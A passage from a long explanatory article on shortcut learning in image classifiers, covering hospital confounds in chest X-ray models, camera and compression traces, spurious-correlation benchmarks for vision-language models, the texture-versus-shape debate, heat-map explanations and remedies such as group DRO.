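Suppose a model ignores the lungs completely and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. In the collection as a whole, 91.5 percent of the pneumonia cases from these two hospitals come from Mount Sinai, and 79.9 percent of the other X-rays come from NIH. Among the pairs of X-rays that the AUC compares, those from the same hospital are ties and count as half, so the AUC is

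$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799\right) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured a score of 0.861 on their test set for a model that used no medical information in the picture. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so such a model could look like a fairly good pneumonia detector.

They then trained real detectors on X-rays from one hospital or both. The table gives the AUC of each on new patients.

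| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a combined test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far higher than its AUC at either hospital alone. At each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained only there. The higher combined AUC came from comparing patients at different hospitals, where recognising the hospital helps. A doctor needs to rank patients at the same hospital, and recognising the hospital is no use for that.

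To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 percent of cases overall. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the trained network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. When the disease was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on the internal test but not in Indiana.

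The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so these results do not show that the shortcut made it worse at a new hospital than the alternatives. That AUC is imprecise because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and its plausible range is 0.745 to 0.885. The clearest harm was that the internal AUC of 0.931 greatly overstated how well the network would perform at a new hospital.

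COVID-19 detectors later showed the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another from different hospitals. The networks did well on new X-rays from the first collection but lost half of their predictive performance on the second.

The researchers had expected fewer spurious correlations in the second collection because all of its X-rays came from a single region. To check, they swapped the two collections, and the networks trained on the second also did well on X-rays from that collection and badly on those from the first. Using similar hospitals is evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

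Cleaning the pictures does not always remove shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attempt to remove known differences between X-rays of COVID-19 and of other pneumonia. The researchers avoided comparing children with adults, left out low-resolution pictures taken from PDF files, and cropped each X-ray to the lungs. Their networks still learned to recognise where the data came from. The researchers suggest this could be because very sick patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand, or because a hospital may use one machine only on its COVID-19 ward.

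The second possibility is hard to rule out by looking at the images, since a radiologist may not be able to see a machine's characteristic pattern. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (2023), Roberts and colleagues concluded in a systematic review that the COVID-19 models they examined had no potential clinical use, because of flaws in their methods and biases in the data.

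### Traces of the camera

Later research has found that cameras and software leave usable traces in ordinary photographs too. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use for many tasks. They asked whether these networks use traces of how a photograph was taken or saved, such as the camera model or the strength of JPEG compression. JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, saves space by discarding fine detail, which slightly alters the pixels.

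The researchers first checked whether such traces are associated with what a picture shows. They used Cramér's V, a measure of association that is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. Cramér's V between compression settings and image category was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. Both values are low, but the association was stronger in ImageNet-21k, and networks trained on that collection were also more sensitive to compression.

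That comparison could reflect other differences between the collections, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet category. For each training run, they compressed a chosen share of the images with their category's setting and the rest with a random one. They trained a 50-layer network from scratch each time.

Once the link between compression setting and category was strong, strengthening it further made the network worse at recognising the original test pictures. But when the researchers compressed the test pictures by the same scheme as the training pictures, accuracy rose with the strength of the link. In an in-distribution test, the networks that relied most on compression would therefore have looked like the best ones. Networks trained this way also became better at detecting resizing and the make of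 the camera, which the experiment had not linked to the categories. They seem to have learned to use faint pixel patterns in general.

Captioned pictures have correlations of the same kind. About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a large collection from the web, still have a record of the camera settings. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, as expected of photographs taken from the side of a pitch. They then trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, in which the association between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual, normal or stronger than usual. Camera settings interfered most with recognition in the encoders trained on the strongest association, which were also the worst at recognising what the pictures showed.

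The effect on a normally trained network is much smaller than in the extreme cases. Stojnić and colleagues measured it by labelling each test picture according to the most similar training pictures. They compared accuracy when the training pictures of the correct category had the same compression as the test picture and when those of the wrong categories did instead. For a network trained on computer-generated pictures of the ImageNet categories, accuracy differed by 2 percentage points, and by 6 in the same test with resizing. The researchers describe this as comparable to training on the real photographs, and they call the normally trained network's sensitivity mild.

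A comparison of the layers fits this description. Traces of compression were easy to detect in the early layers of every network. In the normally trained network, they faded in the deeper layers, which hold more information about what the picture shows. In the network trained with a strong artificial link, they grew clearer in those layers.

Even a mild dependence on these traces may matter when the network is given a different kind of picture. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion to the training pictures made the network less sensitive to the traces, and its accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4 to 30.0 percent. This is only weak evidence that the traces had been causing errors on sketches, because a network that relies less on colour should do better on sketches anyway.

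The same sensitivity to faint pixel patterns makes networks better at telling generated pictures from photographs, a task for which the patterns are the intended feature.

### Do large vision-language models still take shortcuts?

A large vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers questions in words. It is trained on a wide variety of pictures and tasks, which may include enough cows on beaches that it stops relying on grass to recognize a cow. That variety also makes shortcuts harder to look for, because nobody can list every pair of features in billions of pictures and there is no single set of labels to compare them with.

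Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore worked backwards from a model's errors:

1. They gave 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which got 11,225 of them wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain, and it proposed 1,717.
3. People reviewed the proposals and accepted 194.
4. For each accepted case, an image generator made ten new pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer stayed the same.
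5. The researchers kept a case only if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

This left 124 correlations. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model answers that the weather is rainy. In another, somebody walks with ski poles, and the model answers that they are skiing.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original photographs, on the synthetic pictures with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions drawn at random from the same sources. Four of them did as follows:

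| | Original photographs | Synthetic pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The o3 model was the best of the 15 on ordinary questions, but it was right only half the time on the synthetic pictures. All 15 models scored below chance on the original photographs. A model that merely failed to understand a picture would score at about chance level, so the lower scores suggest that something in these photographs led the models to a particular wrong answer.

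### What the selection does to the scores

The researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had gotten wrong, which lowers its score and the scores of models that make similar mistakes. The scores therefore do not show how often the models take shortcuts. People confirmed a spurious correlation for 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 errors, or 1.7 percent. The true share could be higher, because people reviewed only cases that GPT-4o had proposed, but the figure does not support the idea that shortcuts cause most of its mistakes.

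The last step of the selection exaggerates the effect further. Suppose a feature makes no difference, and each of the three models is right on 60 percent of the pictures with or without it. With ten pictures in each set and independent errors, at least one model would show a gap of 30 points or more by chance about a third of the time. The researchers kept 124 of 194 cases, nearly two thirds, so many of the effects are probably real. But the average gap in the cases they kept is likely larger than it would be on new pictures. This matters less for o3, which was not used in the selection.

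Some of the 124 cases are also doubtful examples of shortcuts. In the largest group, 37 percent of the cases, the most prominent object distracts the model. For example, a person is jumping in the centre of the picture, but the question is about someone sitting in the corner. Another group contains look-alikes, such as a mannequin that the model mistakes for a person. In both groups, the model may have failed to find or recognise the right object without having learned a misleading correlation from the training data. The umbrella and ski-pole cases fit the definition of a shortcut much better, and cases like these, in which objects usually appear together, make up 33 percent of the total.

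In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the effect's typical size, because they did not start from a model's errors. They took 757 photographs of everyday scenes and used an image generator to replace one object in each with another that rarely appears in such a scene. They then asked models whether another object, which had not been replaced, was in the picture. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together might miss a pair of skis, for example, once a bear has replaced the skier.

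Replacing the companion lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o fell from 79.1 to 75.5 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 81.9 to 73.8 percent. The editing may have caused part of the drop, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can damage neighbouring objects or leave them looking unnatural. Companions affect these models' answers, but the effect was far smaller on these pictures, which nobody had selected for errors, than in SpuriVerse.

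### Prompting and fine-tuning

Warning a model about spurious features helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on three models. The first asked the model to reason step by step. The second warned it about spurious features and asked it to list them, then answer without relying on them. With the warning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.9 to 58.1 percent on the synthetic pictures and from 16.1 to 41.9 percent on the original photographs. Step-by-step reasoning helped less. Even with the warning, the best of the three models reached only 51.6 percent on the original photographs, about 11 points better than guessing.

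Further training, or fine-tuning, had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the synthetic pictures for most of the correlations and tested them on correlations left out of training. They also tried fine-tuning on a mixture of these pictures and ordinary questions.

| | Original photographs, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
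|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama, pictures with misleading features | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama, mixture | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen, pictures with misleading features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen, mixture | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions alone did not produce these gains. It raised Llama's score on the original photographs only to 48.8 percent and slightly lowered Qwen's. The gains therefore depended on the content of the added pictures, and they extended to correlations absent from the fine-tuning data.

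Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because shortcuts had been contributing to it. The models may instead have learned to reject whichever answer seems most obvious. In every synthetic picture used for fine-tuning, the most obvious clue pointed to a wrong answer, so this rule could work well on such pictures, including those with unfamiliar clues. It would be a new shortcut, and it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

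The loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions fits either explanation, as do the mixture's smaller gain and smaller loss. A fairer test would use pairs of pictures in which the same clue is misleading in one and helpful in the other. A model that uses the whole scene should get both right, while one that has learned to answer against obvious clues would fail when the clue is helpful.

### Models in 2026

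OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all of the models in these tests with more capable ones, so the scores show how models performed in 2024 and 2025. Newer models still use shortcuts, at least the small ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. It tested for shortcuts by hiding an object, leaving its usual background visible, and asking whether the object was there. Training the models to drop such links between object and background consistently reduced their errors, which suggests the models had been relying on those links.

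The best recent evidence on the strongest models concerns mistakes on easy questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Each group has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

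The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four versions, and on average the models answered every version correctly on every repeated try in 86 percent of the groups. The best model, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with mistakes on questions about text and symbols.

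The lower consistency score is not by itself a sign of shortcuts, because random errors would also lower it. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The questions were also selected for difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. This selection is milder than the one in SpuriVerse, and the newer models have clearly overcome most of the difficulties it picked out.

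Two other tests from late 2026 also point to perception as a weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53 percent of 8,573 failed attempts at questions requiring visual intuition to perception, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. The most common single fault, at 21 percent, was missing a decisive visual clue. *HumanSightBench* (2026) had 2,876 questions, 16 percent of which all eight models first tested got wrong in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first in 11 of the 21 abilities measured but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

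A perception error is not necessarily a shortcut. A model asked to count the steaming mugs in a photograph may get the number wrong because it cannot detect faint steam, which involves no misleading correlation. It could also get the same wrong number because it has learned that mugs of coffee in photographs usually steam, and assumes each one does without checking.

Similar mistakes across models are also not enough to show that the models learned a shortcut. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed the same task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. This could happen because the models learned the same correlation from similar training data, or because the task depended on a detail that all of them find hard to see.

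Editing the picture could distinguish between the two explanations, as it did for the horse tag. Researchers could leave the mugs and their steam unchanged but put them in a scene where steam is less common, for instance on a shop shelf instead of a café table. If the model's count changes with the scene, it is relying on what usually appears with mugs. If it makes the same mistake in both scenes, it more likely cannot detect the steam.

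## How to find out which feature a classifier uses

Saying that a classifier "uses" a feature may mean only that its internal activations encode the feature. It may also mean that the classifier's predictions follow the feature when another cue points to a different label, or that its accuracy falls when the feature is removed.

Suppose the machine with a microphone and a camera adds 4 to its score for a meow and subtracts 4 for silence. It adds 2 if the animal looks like a cat and subtracts 2 if it does not. Its vision network also computes the colour of the coat, but gives it a weight of zero. The machine detects all three features, but the meow affects the score more than the look does. A mute cat scores −4 + 2 = −2, which gives a probability of 0.12 that it is a cat. The meow is not necessary, though, because if the engineers remove the sound's contribution from the score, the look still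 gives the right answer whenever the photograph is clear.

A classifier's accuracy can also depend more on a feature to which it gives less weight. Suppose the animal's look has a weight of 4 and its sound a weight of 2, and a third of the photographs are too dark to show the animal. In a well-lit photograph of a mute cat, the look outweighs the sound. But removing the sound reduces accuracy to about 83 percent, because the classifier can only guess on the dark photographs, while removing the look still leaves accuracy at 98.5 percent.

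Each meaning has its own test, and a fourth test compares pairs of images:

| Question | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network detect the feature? | Train a simple classifier to read the feature from the network's internal numbers | The network may contain the feature and ignore it |
| Which feature does it prefer? | Show images in which two features point to different labels | One cue may be stronger or cover more of the image |
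| Does it need the feature? | Remove the feature and measure accuracy | The edit may damage other features or add false clues |
| Does the feature change its answer? | Compare pairs of images that differ only in that feature | Somebody has to choose the feature |

Decoding a feature from a classifier's activations is the weakest evidence that the classifier uses it. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape from untrained networks, which were not yet using either feature.

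Anyone who removes a feature must decide what to put in its place. If the engineers mute the recordings, the first machine treats the silence as evidence against "cat" and mislabels every cat. Its accuracy drops to about 50 percent, which wrongly suggests that it cannot identify cats without the meow.

Paired images avoid some of these problems because everything else stays the same, as in the pairs that SpuriVerse's makers tried to generate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the comparison into a number. They take images that a model does not assign to class $j$, add the suspected signal to each, and count how many change to $j$:

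$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\left[\text{answer is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it}\right]$$

A score near 1 means that the signal alone is nearly always enough to produce the answer.

### Elephant skin on a cat

The dispute over texture shows that conclusions about which feature a classifier uses depend heavily on the choice of test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, as many researchers then assumed. The networks did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but these look so unlike photographs that the result was hard to interpret.

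The researchers therefore made images with conflicting cues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71 percent for the original photograph. For the repainted cat, it gave "Indian elephant" 64 percent, and its top three answers included no cats.

The full test had 1,280 images in 16 categories. Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people answered with the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1 percent of the time. For three other networks, the figure was between 17 and 43 percent.

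Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the images and to the way people answered. They argue that:

- The textures contained other cues, such as colour and pieces of outline. For man-made objects, the "texture" was often a crowd of the objects themselves, such as many bottles side by side.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. This makes it more available, to use the term from the work on circles and squares.
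- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about the background. When they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' bias toward texture weakened. The researchers found these images harder to interpret because the outline and the texture were less clearly separate.

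Only people saw the icons, so the icons could have exaggerated the human preference for shape but cannot explain the networks' answers. Participants who were told to go by texture still chose the shape substantially more often than the networks did, but they clicked on the same icons, so this control does not rule out that the icons influenced them.

### Taking the texture away

Burgert and colleagues argue that testing a network on images with conflicting cues measures the wrong thing, because the network may follow the more conspicuous cue in a strange picture without depending on it in ordinary ones. They therefore removed one kind of feature at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained.

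The researchers reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, by cutting each picture into a grid of 9 squares and shuffling them. Using a grid of 36 squares also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of names instead of icons.

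The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| | Less texture | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the local shapes were broken. With newer training methods, the same architecture kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy on the images with broken shapes. CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, came closest to people.

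These results are evidence against the idea that such networks recognise objects by texture alone. They are weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because the edits differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape such edits leave in ImageNet pictures. With almost the same settings as in the experiment, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture by their measure, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18 percent of the shape. Comparing the 80 and 28 percent therefore means comparing a partial loss of texture with a nearly complete loss of shape. The comparison between people and networks does not have this problem, since both saw the same edited pictures.

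Another limitation is that the researchers mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. These photographs probably contain several clear cues, so a network that loses one can still use the others. Removing texture might reduce accuracy more on more ordinary photographs. The selection may also have favoured ResNet-50 over other designs. With basic training, ResNet-50 scored 95.4 percent on the unedited pictures, the highest of the 12 networks tested.

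Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet, which could cause a network to make errors whichever features it normally uses. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some newer training methods alter pictures in similar ways. Part of the improvement from 28 to 62 percent may therefore come from training on altered pictures.

### What the two studies support together

The results are compatible because the feature a classifier follows in a conflict may not be the only one it needs to be accurate. ResNet-50 can follow texture when texture and shape disagree, yet still lose much of its accuracy when the usual outlines of objects are broken.

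They may even have a common cause. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the 9 squares are about 75 pixels across and the 36 squares about 37. ResNet-50 performed fairly well with the larger squares but not with the smaller ones, which suggests that it relies on intact parts of an object more than on their arrangement. A network that relies on parts would also classify a picture filled with fragments of bottles as "bottle", whatever the overall outline. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a patch of elephant skin contains no recognisable part of an elephant. Texture or colour probably determined the classification in that case.

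Neither study supports the claim that convolutional networks favour texture by nature. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". When they trained ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its preference for shape rose from 22 to 81 percent.

The features a network relies on also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images and found that texture mattered more for aerial and satellite pictures, where a field or a residential area is largely a pattern. Colour mattered more in most of the medical datasets they tested. A result from ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of which feature an X-ray classifier relies on.

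### Heat maps and the husky in the snow

All of these tests require someone to name a feature first. A heat map, like the pixel maps that led researchers to the horse tag, only marks parts of a picture, and people then have to work out what those parts have in common.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then looks for weights $w_i$ that predict these probabilities from the visible patches, by making this sum small:

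$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\left(f(z) - \sum_i w_i z_i\right)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey, and $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for that copy. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies closer to the original. LIME limits the number of patches with a non-zero weight, and the map shows the patches that raised the probability most.

In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise.

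Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, and the two errors were on pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students then saw the same pictures with heat maps.

| | Before the heat maps | After the heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

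The study shows that a heat map can help people recognise a shortcut. It does not show that a classifier trained in the usual way confuses huskies with wolves, although later accounts sometimes present it that way. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, say it showed that Google's Inception network relied on snow. Inception supplied the features, but the classifier learned its decision rule from the 20 hand-picked photographs.

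The conditions were also favourable, because snow is easy to see and name, and the ten pictures included an exception of each kind. Every student answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group took a second look without heat maps, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the pictures for longer.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations under harder conditions. They planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single category: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. They used the paired test to confirm which models relied on a signal. A "spurious" model scored above 0.85, and a "normal" model scored below 0.1 for every signal and category.

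Four heat-map methods revealed the tag when the researchers knew about it and used pictures that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag, where 1 means identical. All four methods were poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The maps also gave false positives. When a normal model received a hand X-ray with a tag, its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 in similarity to the ideal map for a model that relied on the tag. A map may mark a tag because it is conspicuous, even if the tag hardly affects the model's answer.

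People who don't suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one. For three of the four methods, the spurious and normal models' maps of hand X-rays without a tag had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But someone checking a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and nothing in the picture would help them connect the difference to a tag.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, is more direct evidence. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were warned about possible spurious signals and others were not. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on such a signal:

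| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less confident, but without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty classifiers. When people were warned, only the group that saw explanations based on named concepts clearly rejected them. That method measures how strongly a classifier's answer depends on a concept such as "stripes", so someone must first choose which concepts to test.

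*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of an image, so a heat map cannot mark them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Greying out individual patches cannot explain that label because the tone covers the whole picture.

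Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, found a similar problem with CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender. Their heat maps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes. That pattern looks sensible for a hair-colour classifier and does not make the gender shortcut obvious.

Researchers have instead searched the data for shortcuts. They trained a network to compress each picture into 10 or 32 numbers and reconstruct it, then found the numbers that best separated the labels. To see what one of these numbers represented, they changed it and reconstructed the picture. In a collection of lemon photographs, one number represented zoom, which helped separate the labels because the bad lemons tended to be photographed in close-up.

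The method also works on sound. In recordings of real and faked voices, it found that the length of the silence at the start correlated with the label. In all six datasets tested, a person had to examine only the top three candidates to find the shortcut. But the search only finds features that a classifier could exploit, so a paired or removal test is still needed to check whether a particular classifier does.

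### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Newer methods try to automate more of the search. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts inside vision transformers. They train a second network to imitate part of the transformer's computation. This network has many units, but only a few are active at a time. Each unit ideally represents one concept, such as "wheels", which people can identify from the pictures that activate the unit most.

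The method then compares how strongly each concept is connected to a category with how often the concept appears in pictures of that category. A concept that is strongly connected but rarely appears is a suspected shortcut. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". An earlier study had found the same two shortcuts with human help.

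To check that the connections matter, Chen and colleagues set the ten most strongly connected concepts for a category to their average values. Using the average avoids the problem of the muted recordings, where the replacement was itself a clue. Over 50 random ImageNet categories, mean accuracy changed as follows:

| | No change | Ten random concepts | Ten strongest concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
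| DINO, trained without labels | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The models clearly depend on the concepts that the method ranks highly, and CLIP depends on them most. The paper does not show how many of the suspected shortcuts are real, because it gives only two categories as examples and does not report a rate of false alarms.

The search would also miss the meow, because Chen and colleagues treat a concept as "causal" if it has a strong connection and is usually present, and 98 percent of the cats meow. It would flag the meow only in a collection where many cats are silent, such as recordings from the throat clinic. The method works best for shortcuts that are uncommon in the pictures used for the check.

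In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) automate the reading of heat maps by comparing three networks: the one being examined, a reference network trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected spurious feature, such as the background.

For each picture, they divide the three heat maps into a grid and rank the squares by importance. They then use the reference network's ranking to predict the other two, subtract the predictions, and correlate what is left. A high correlation means that the examined network relies on the same parts of the picture as the background network, beyond what the task explains. Finally, a program groups pictures with similar patterns.

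Achara and colleagues tested this on five image collections, including CelebA, Waterbirds and chest X-rays, after deliberately strengthening a spurious correlation in each. They learned the patterns from half of the test pictures and used those patterns to pick the riskiest fifth of the other half. That fifth contained far more than a fifth of the errors.

Covering parts of the images gave less clear results. Covering the regions linked to the task usually lowered accuracy more than covering random regions. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut sometimes narrowed the accuracy gap between groups and sometimes widened it. A partly covered image is also unlike the training data.

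This method finds where a shortcut appears and which pictures it affects, but someone has to name and label the spurious feature before the third network can learn it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes similar requirements in other detection methods. Some assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended feature, or that the data contain exceptions. Others rely on an expert to decide which features are spurious.

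### A test for the meow

The simplest way to test whether the machine relies on the meow is to edit the recordings. The engineers take 20 recordings of silent dogs that the machine labels correctly, add a meow to each and leave everything else unchanged. They also take 20 recordings of meowing cats and replace the meow with background noise from the same room. All 40 answers should change if the machine relies on the meow, and none should change if it relies on how the animals look.

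This test needs no mute cats and only a few animals to be decisive. If adding a meow changed the answer for only half of all silent dogs, the chance of it changing all 20 answers would be less than one in a million. As a control, the engineers should add an equally loud bark to other recordings, in case any loud noise makes the machine answer "cat".

To think of this test, the engineers must already suspect that the machine may rely on meows, and realise that some cats don't meow. A heat map of the recording would mark the meow, but someone who has never considered cats that don't meow would take this as a sign that the machine works.

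Switching off the microphone requires less foresight because the engineers only need to know that the machine has one. A large drop in accuracy would mean either that the machine relies on sound or that it uses silence as a clue. The engineers would still have to guess which sound to edit.

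## How far shortcuts can be removed

Engineers who know that their machine relies on the meow can do more about it than those who only suspect a fault, so remedies differ mainly in what the engineers must know. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the remedies into three kinds. Some need a group label, such as "cat, mute", for every training example. Others need group labels only for a validation set, a smaller set of examples held back from training and used to choose settings. The rest need no group labels.

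### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of whichever group the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{g}\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \text{loss}_i(\theta)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Training only on the current worst group at each step can be unstable. The algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, starting with equal weights, and repeats four steps:

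1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight.

Suppose standard training has produced the meow model, with a loss of 3.92 on each mute cat, 4.60 on each impostor and almost zero on the other animals. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, mute cats and impostors together have about 99 percent of the weight after ten draws from each group.

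A machine with only a microphone cannot lower its loss on mute cats without raising it on other silent animals. Its lowest possible worst-group loss is 0.69, which it reaches by giving every animal a 0.5 probability of being a cat. Group DRO would therefore remove the shortcut but leave the machine guessing. The method helps only if the input includes something that identifies cats better than sound, such as a photograph.

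Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training at two strengths of the penalty on large weights. The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in testing:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual penalty | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Standard training, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
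| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

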